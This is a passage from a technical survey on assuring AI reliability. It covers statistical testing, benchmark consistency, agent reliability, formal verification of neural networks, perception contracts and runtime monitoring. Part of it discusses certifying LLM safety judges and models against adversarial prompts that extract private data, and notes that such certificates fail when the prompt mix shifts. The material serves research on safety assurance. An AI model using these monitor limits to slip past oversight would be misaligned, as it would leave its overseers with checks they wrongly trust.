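An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can justify more confidence. In a simple version of the model, prior belief acts like b extra hours of failure-free running, and the probability becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). For an even chance of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, b has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

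Littlewood and Strigini consider what could justify a belief that strong. A development method's past success is weak evidence. If all n previous projects succeeded, an observer who began with no knowledge should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, which is only 11/12 after ten projects. Separate teams can write several versions of the program and combine their outputs, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. After the 40th failure in one command-and-control system, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Proofs may contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product rather than to the product in the real world. Combining all this evidence helps, but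 Littlewood and Strigini judge that the reliability it can support is still far below ultra-high levels.

Their argument concerns what people can know before a system enters service. The system may well be reliable enough, and long use can eventually show that it is, as it did for telephone switches that met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. The problem is less severe for cars because the US death rate, assuming an average speed of 25 mph, is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aircraft figure. A large fleet can drive enough miles to test for a rate of that size, but the test exposes the public to the risk.

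According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Engineers can avoid the problem by designing the surroundings so that nobody's safety depends on near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

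### One success and consistent success

A language model can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so developers who ask each benchmark question only once can't tell whether the model always fails the same questions or fails at random. Suppose it scores 96%. It may always fail the same 4% of questions, in which case developers can look for them and avoid using the model on them. Or it may have a 4% chance of failing any question, and then asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 0.5%.

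*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, which might rename the characters or rearrange the picture. At least three of four people had to solve each original without tools, and at least one of five AI models had to fail it at least once in four tries.

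Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. Their strictest score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. For a question with c correct answers in six runs, they calculate the share of all possible sets of four runs that are entirely correct:

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. They then multiply the results for the four questions. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a family score of 33%.

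The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and each could solve at least one question in every family. But their family scores averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy also became large differences in family score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

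On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it got wrong in only some. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were on questions it got wrong every time. If its failures had been spread randomly across its answers, its family score would have been about 70% instead of 92.4%.

In most of the families where a leading model failed, it failed on just one of the four question variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and mostly solved the other three. A tester who tries only one variant can therefore easily miss a failure on another that looks equally easy. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but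 only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made models fail. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody asked them the same question several times.

### Agents and long tasks

An AI agent takes many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database, so it has more chances to go wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. For a task with success rate s, they measure consistency as (2s − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

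Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably over the two years of model releases they studied, but consistency remained low. Many agents handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when the instructions were reworded. They exclude safety violations from their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The newest models they tested, from mid-2026, are older than those at the top of Kelly and colleagues' ranking.

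A benchmark's average can be very stable even when individual results vary. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the models' average scores correlated at 0.98 or higher between rounds of testing, but only 79% of individual tests had the same outcome in all three rounds. The average is good enough for ranking models, but it is less useful to someone who needs one particular job done.

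The evaluation group METR measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. By definition, a model with a 27-hour horizon is expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length.

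METR also calculates horizons at 80% success, and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* why it doesn't do so at 99%. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By the 3/n rule, an agent would need about 300 successes in a row to show 99% success at just one task length. By comparison, Fithian (2026) had 228 tasks of all lengths for the re-analysis of METR's horizons in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

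METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Fithian's results are a reason for caution about this extrapolation. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. A tenfold increase in the horizon therefore does not always represent the same amount of progress.

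A horizon also depends on the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's data. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough, since Naam had to reconstruct the estimates from a separate benchmark index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a customer who wants an agent for one kind of work would still do better to test it on a sample of that work.

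### Certifying a language model from samples

Testers can apply the same statistics to a language model if they can describe its domain as a probability distribution over prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions. The tester writes a program that generates random prompts, for example by walking through a graph of related questions to build a conversation. The software sends independent prompts to the model, counts the acceptable responses, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response. The method needs only the model's responses, so it also works for commercial models whose internals are secret.

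Chaudhary and colleagues generated driving scenes of right turns in rain and asked Qwen-VL, an image-and-text model, what the car should do. They found with high confidence that at least 90% of its responses in this condition would be unsafe. In another test, Qwen-3 (4B), a small text model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information in response to adversarial prompts.

Such a certificate covers only the distribution that the program describes. It does not establish that this distribution resembles what users will send, or that the grader labels responses correctly. It also gives weak protection against an attacker who searches for prompts that make the model fail. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 random prompts will fail much more often for someone who has found such a prompt and keeps sending it.

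Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify a different component, a judge that labels another model's responses as safe or unsafe. The 3/n rule assumes that developers did not train the judge on the test cases. Lamb and colleagues use the same labelled examples for training and for the certificate, and pay for this with a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. If the judge makes no mistakes on n examples, the 95% limit on its error rate is roughly

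(0.69 × L + ln(20 × (2 + √(2n))))/n,

where L is slightly more than the number of bits.

In one set-up, the developers adapt an existing judge by storing one adjustable number for each of its 32 layers. Lamb and colleagues reduce the description from 576 bits to 80 by having the layers share one scaling factor. If the judge made no mistakes on 10,000 training examples, this would lower the upper limit on its error rate from about 4% to 0.7%. If it made no mistakes on 10,000 fresh test cases, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.03%, so the method is most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside.

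The certificate holds only while the monitored model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), the way it generates text and the mix of users' prompts stay the same. If the developers update the monitored model, they have to recompute the certificate, even if the judge hasn't changed.

A small change in the distribution can invalidate a bound. Suppose testers have shown that a language model fails on at most 1% of prompts, and later 5% of its prompts come from a source they never sampled. The model might fail on all of these, so the guaranteed limit rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Stricter bounds are even easier to invalidate. If the delivery company has shown that its vehicle fails in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters, but 1 encounter in 1,000 is of a kind missing from its tests, it can only guarantee a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000.

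## Proving properties over the whole domain

A formal guarantee, unlike a test, covers the cases that nobody thought to sample, but engineers can get one only if they can describe the domain and the requirement mathematically.

### The verification problem

For a neural network f, the claim to prove has this form:

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.

X is the set of inputs the claim covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For an aircraft, X might be every situation in which another plane is directly ahead, and Y might be any advice to turn. A verification tool looks for a proof that every input in X gives an output in Y, or for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds neither in the time allowed, the claim is neither proved nor disproved.

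A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. In many networks it then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose y must be at most 1.5. There are infinitely many input pairs, so nobody can try them all. Interval propagation passes whole ranges through the network instead. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of x₂ − x₁, so y lies between 0 and 2.

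This bound is correct but too loose to settle the requirement. The true maximum is 1, which the network reaches when one input is 1 and the other is 0. The calculation allowed both differences to be positive at once, which can't happen because each is the negative of the other.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers this fact. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the same holds with the roles reversed. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

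This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the interval bound to 1.5, which is just enough here, and halving the range of x₂ as well lowers it to 1.

Tighter bounds save splitting. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so

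y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the tool can complete the proof without splitting anything. In larger networks the lines fit less closely, so tools usually need both techniques.

A verification method is sound if its answers are always right, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, since on its own it could never settle "at most 1.5". Branch and bound over the ReLUs is both sound and complete, because once the tool has fixed each ReLU as active (positive) or inactive (zero), the network is linear and its exact maximum is easy to calculate. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such cases.

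### ACAS Xu

An early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the tests could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

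With 300 ReLUs, each network has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, then repairs the mismatch. Only after five repairs does it split on a ReLU, which means handling its active and inactive cases separately. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

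They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
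| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The cases that Katz and colleagues settled took about ten days of computing time in total. The counterexample to the last property was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and they expected retraining to fix the mismatch.

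Today's tools are far faster. In a 2026 competition, three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, mostly within a few seconds each. The property that timed out in 2017 turned out to be false, and the leading tool found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

### The state of the art in 2026

That competition is VNN-COMP, whose organisers run verification tools on the same problems and on equally priced hardware. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

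The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Almost all of the 209 it left open involve images. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | False | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
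| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and the winner settled every problem on it. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters but use more complicated operations than ReLUs. Large language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters.

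The scores are low partly because the robustness benchmark's designers deliberately favoured slow problems. Across all 60,000 problems they drew from, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. Among these classifiers, those that sort pictures into ten categories are about 84% accurate when trained to withstand small changes to the pictures, but only about 57% accurate when trained to withstand changes four times as large.

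A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but this result needs particular caution. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reports proofs would rarely be caught on it. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

Even a sound algorithm can give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. Some benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner received one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished second and received no penalties.

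Rounding is another source of error. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls Reluplex sound and complete, which is true in exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they acknowledge that they can't guarantee soundness. The deployed network also rounds, so its output can differ slightly from the output in the proof. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

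### Why perception is harder

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles as inputs, so engineers can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as limits on a distance and an angle. A pedestrian detector receives only pixel values from a camera, and engineers can't write down X for it without a formula for the images that show a pedestrian.

Most of the competition's image benchmarks therefore use a much smaller X. They start from one labelled picture and test whether the answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly, a property called local robustness. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera may move by a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian taking one step changes the picture far more. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts these artificial changes with practical ones,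 such as rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

Another approach replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces pictures. In one benchmark, the generator turns a distance and four values describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools treat both networks as one with five inputs, so a proof can cover a continuous range of scenes. Of 21 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8, found counterexamples to 12 and left 1 unresolved. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include every picture a real camera might take.

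The same difficulty arises with text. A benchmark on chatbot safety converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around generated paraphrases of each sentence. Verification tools must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label, or find a counterexample. The winning tool solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A paraphrase that wasn't used to draw the box could still fall outside it, and a counterexample might not correspond to any real sentence.

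### Joining a test to a proof

Engineers can instead test the perception system and prove that the rest of the vehicle is safe as long as perception is accurate enough. An assume-guarantee contract connects the tests to the proof. It states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold, so one component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption.

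Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, use an automatic emergency braking system as an example. Perception estimates the distance to the car in front, a controller decides when to brake, and the brakes slow the car. Here is a contract for a similar controller, with invented numbers:

> Assume:
>
> 1. The car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) or less, and the vehicle ahead is stationary and comes into view at least 60 metres away.
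> 2. A new distance estimate, accurate to within 2 metres, arrives every 0.1 seconds.
> 3. From at most 0.2 seconds after a command to brake fully, the car slows by at least 6 m/s every second until it stops.
>
> Guarantee: the car stops before it reaches the vehicle.

The controller orders full braking as soon as an estimate is 26 metres or less, and keeps the brakes on until the car stops. To prove the guarantee, take the last estimate above 26 metres. The true distance at that moment is more than 24 metres. The next estimate arrives 0.1 seconds later and triggers the brakes, which need up to 0.2 seconds to act. In those 0.3 seconds the car covers at most 4.5 metres. Braking then takes at most

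15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.

The total is 23.25 metres, so the car stops at least 0.75 metres short of the vehicle.

The learned part of the system appears only in assumption 2, which the company can test. Suppose it records 3,000 approaches to stationary vehicles, and no estimate is wrong by more than 2 metres. The 3/n rule then gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of approaches contain a larger error. The proof rules out a collision in all the others, so at most 0.1% of approaches end in a collision, provided that assumptions 1 and 3 hold and future approaches resemble the recorded ones.

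The company has to count approaches rather than single estimates, because at full speed the car receives about 23 estimates between 60 and 26 metres. If 0.1% of single estimates were wrong, up to 2.3% of approaches could contain a wrong one. If the company can show only that the brakes fail in at most 0.01% of approaches, also at 95% confidence, the combined limit rises to 0.11% and the confidence falls to 90%.

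A perception contract is a contract for the perception system itself. As defined in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), it assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state. The set must be large enough to include whatever the perception system outputs, and small enough that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted estimate it receives. In the braking example, the set runs from 2 metres below the true distance to 2 metres above it. The proof would still work with errors of up to 2.75 metres, but not with larger ones.

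Sometimes engineers can prove part of the perception contract too. Vin and colleagues describe a system that has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a learned model and has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within 2 metres of the truth, the middle one must be as well. So when both conditions hold, the estimate is accurate even if the camera is completely wrong.

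The company then needs to test only the remaining conditions. If these make up 20% of driving, and tests show that the failure rate there is at most 0.1%, the overall failure rate is at most 0.02%. In simulated braking and drone examples, Vin and colleagues got stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. When one component changes, the evidence for the others also remains valid. But the method assumes that the manufacturers' guarantees are correct, and its results depend on them.

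### When the assumption is false

Suppose fog makes the camera overestimate every distance by 10 metres, and the car has no other sensor. Assumption 2 is then false, so the proof doesn't apply. When the estimate reaches 26 metres, the car is actually 16 metres from the vehicle. It covers 3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 13, but at 15 m/s it needs 18.75 metres to stop. It hits the vehicle at about 30 km/h.

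A false assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. If the camera underestimated distances by 10 metres, the car would brake early. The contract doesn't distinguish between braking early and crashing. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) criticises contracts for failing to quantify safety once an assumption fails.

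Their alternative is to model the errors. They study TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. It estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues model each lighting condition separately. They count how often the network gives each answer in each true position, and treat these shares as probabilities:

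probability of answer y in position s = images from s with answer y / all images from s.

Each answer leads to a known steering command, and each command to a known new position. This gives the probability of moving from any position to any other in one step. Repeatedly multiplying the table of these probabilities by itself gives the probabilities after many steps, including the probability of straying too far from the centreline. The method can also combine stretches with different lighting. If the aircraft has a 1% chance of straying during a bright stretch and then, if it hasn't strayed, a 10% chance during a dark one, its total chance of straying is 1% + 99% × 10% = 10.9%.

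This works for a network of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. However, the calculation treats the shares as exact, although they are estimated from a limited number of images. It also draws the error at each step independently, whereas a patch of glare could cause errors at several steps in a row.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) deal with limited data by giving each probability a range and calculating the worst case. They tested this on automatic braking in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11.

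In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues also use ranges, and add a check for new environments. They first calculate a worst-case probability of safe behaviour from data in the original environment. Then they collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there still fall within the ranges. The result is a two-part guarantee, such as "there is a 90% probability that the model fits the new environment, and if it does, at least 98% of trips are safe". If the lighting changes, the 90% figure falls while the 98% figure stays the same.

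In a simulation where a camera tracks a small car climbing a hill, the check reliably separated familiar surroundings from changed ones. But the check needs data from the new environment, so it can't warn a vehicle entering that environment for the first time.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Proving them doesn't show that an aircraft following several pieces of advice in a row will avoid the intruder, because each turn changes the next input. Katz and colleagues left that question open.

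Engineers can use a safety certificate to prove that a system stays safe without following every path it could take. The certificate is a function that marks out a region of safe states. If engineers prove that every step from a state in the region ends in the region, then a system that starts inside never leaves. They have to analyse only one step, but the proof must hold for every state in the region.

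VNN-COMP included 12 problems of this type, based on control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state. The winning tool proved 6 and found counterexamples to the other 6. A related benchmark tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The winner there proved 68 of 80 properties and disproved the rest.

These proofs come closer to covering a whole domain than the image results do, because they apply throughout a region of states and not just around one image. But they assume that the controller knows the true state, which on a vehicle with cameras again depends on the perception system.

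### What a proof leaves open

A proof can't show that the requirement is right. In the ACAS Xu work, 35 networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexamples showed that the requirement was too strict. When a requirement is too weak, the proof succeeds, so there are no counterexamples to expose the problem. The braking contract, for example, would allow a car to brake at full force for a plastic bag, even with a lorry close behind.

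The model of the environment may be wrong too. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small neural network models the drone's physics, so the stability proofs are about that network. A proof about a general-purpose system would need a model of a much larger part of the world.

Finally, the input set may leave out situations that occur in use. The braking contract covers only stationary vehicles that come into view at least 60 metres away, so it excludes a van that pulls out 15 metres ahead, even though the controller will eventually encounter one.

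Verification can help find some of these limits. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents an algorithm that identifies conditions under which an aircraft can land safely by camera, and can also identify conditions that threaten safety, such as a low sun. But it can examine only the conditions its users include. To find any they missed, they have to compare the input set with records of real operation.

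## Detecting departures from the domain and responding to them

A proof that a car will brake in time no longer applies once fog makes its camera overestimate distances, so the car needs to detect the fog while driving. At run time, a system can measure the conditions listed in its operational design domain (ODD), check whether its inputs resemble its training data, judge whether its output is reliable enough to use, and hand over to a fallback if it isn't.

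### Measuring the conditions

An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with the limits in the domain description. ISO's standard, which Shakeri quotes, treats this monitoring as essential for deciding when to ask a human to take over or when to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

The limits need a margin for measurement error. If the delivery vehicle's light sensor can read up to 200 lux too high, the vehicle should stop when the reading falls below 2,200 lux, because the true level might then be below 2,000. At dusk the reading may rise and fall around the limit, making the vehicle stop and start repeatedly. The company can prevent this by setting a higher limit for restarting, such as 2,500 lux.

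A monitor can also estimate a risk instead of giving a yes or no. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose this for automated parking. They trace each hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions with numerical ranges. Moderate rain, for example, is 0.25 to 0.77 cm an hour. The current readings go into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, which estimates how likely the object detector is to work. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, uses failure rates from earlier tests in a similar way. If a detector fails on 1% of foggy images and 0.01% of clear ones, and the readings suggest a 20% chance of fog, the estimated failure rate is

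0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.01% ≈ 0.2%.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software learn the limits from simulated trips. One learned rule permits fast driving in heavy rain only if the fog value is at most 2,615. Their table measures fog as visibility in metres, so the rule, taken literally, lets the car drive fast in heavy rain only when visibility is worse. An engineer would have to catch this before a monitor enforced the rule.

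### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An ODD monitor checks only the conditions on its list. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use both with a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles. Their out-of-distribution detector measures four properties of each picture, including its brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects pictures with extreme values.

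An ODD monitor and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar pictures can each miss what the other detects. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to test pictures but left the position data unchanged. The ODD monitor can't detect this damage because its readings still put the aircraft on a normal approach. If the delivery vehicle turns into an unmapped street that looks like the mapped ones, its pictures are familiar, so only a monitor that compares its position with the map can detect the departure.

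Both can also miss errors that the network makes on familiar pictures. Dario and colleagues therefore add a monitor of the network's internal values. They record the values that accompany correct detections and draw boxes around groups of them. The monitor then rejects any new detection whose values fall outside every box.

The right response depends on why the input caused trouble. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car made for Europe, so the car needs a fallback. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from a handful of images, so the developers need more images of it. If the network failed to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, more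 images may not help.

Training data can also include examples from outside the domain. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures in their dataset were inside the operational design domain (ODD) they had specified. They removed the rest so that their detector would not treat such pictures as familiar.

Monitors raise false alarms too. If the range for each of the four picture properties excludes 1% of the training pictures, the detector could reject up to 4% of ordinary pictures. Dario and colleagues therefore measure a monitor by the errors it stops, the errors it lets through and the correct outputs it rejects, rather than by how well it labels pictures as familiar or unfamiliar.

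Many detectors rely on a classifier's own confidence or internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither shows whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only what separates those two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat. It may also be unsure about a blurry picture of an ordinary cat. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its features. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

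Larger models, more data and combinations of models did not remove the problem. The criticism applies less to monitors designed to predict errors, such as the one that checks the runway detector's internal values. But that monitor would also miss a confident mistake if the internal values looked ordinary.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 80 wrong, including 56 of the 200 it is least confident about. If it abstains on those 200, its coverage falls from 100% to 80% and its selective risk falls from 8% to 3% (24 errors in 800 scans). A radiologist then has to read the other 200, which are harder than average.

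The developers could pick the threshold that gives 3% on these scans, but the result might partly be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that allows for this. The user chooses a target error rate r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on m labelled examples that played no part in its training, and sort them by confidence.
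2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle example. Count the n examples at or above it and the e errors among them.
3. Find the upper limit b on the error rate by solving

   Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed from j = 0 to e,

   where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n, and k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
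5. Repeat from step 2, halving the range of candidates each time, for k rounds in all.

This is the equation for the upper limit after a road test with failures, with δ/k in place of 5%. Any of the k rounds could give a misleading result by chance, so each gets only 1/k of the permitted failure probability, δ. With 25,000 examples and δ = 0.001, k is 15. If the n accepted examples contain no errors, the limit is then 9.6/n instead of 3/n.

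The algorithm returns its last threshold along with the limit b. The user should check that b is below the target, since it may not be if the confidence scores rank the answers badly. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Poor scores make the classifier abstain more often, but the limit still holds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. These are the results for the network ResNet-50, with δ = 0.001:

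| Target error | Coverage in the test | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 71% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 88% | 4.6% |
| 7% | 95% | 6.3% |

The network had to abstain on about 41% of the photographs to reach an error rate of 2%, which was unprecedented at the time. It is now outdated, but the method needs only a confidence score and labelled examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models, choosing the most permissive threshold whose upper confidence limit meets the target.

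Simpler rules for choosing the threshold can fail to keep the error rate within its target. One existing rule for language models adds one imaginary error to the real ones and picks the most permissive threshold at which the total, as a share of accepted answers, is within the target. With a target of 10%, three errors in 40 accepted answers would pass, since 4/40 is 10%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which this rule exceeds its target. As the threshold loosens, the measured error rate drops with every correct answer added and jumps with every wrong one, so a search for the most permissive threshold tends to stop where the rate is low by chance.

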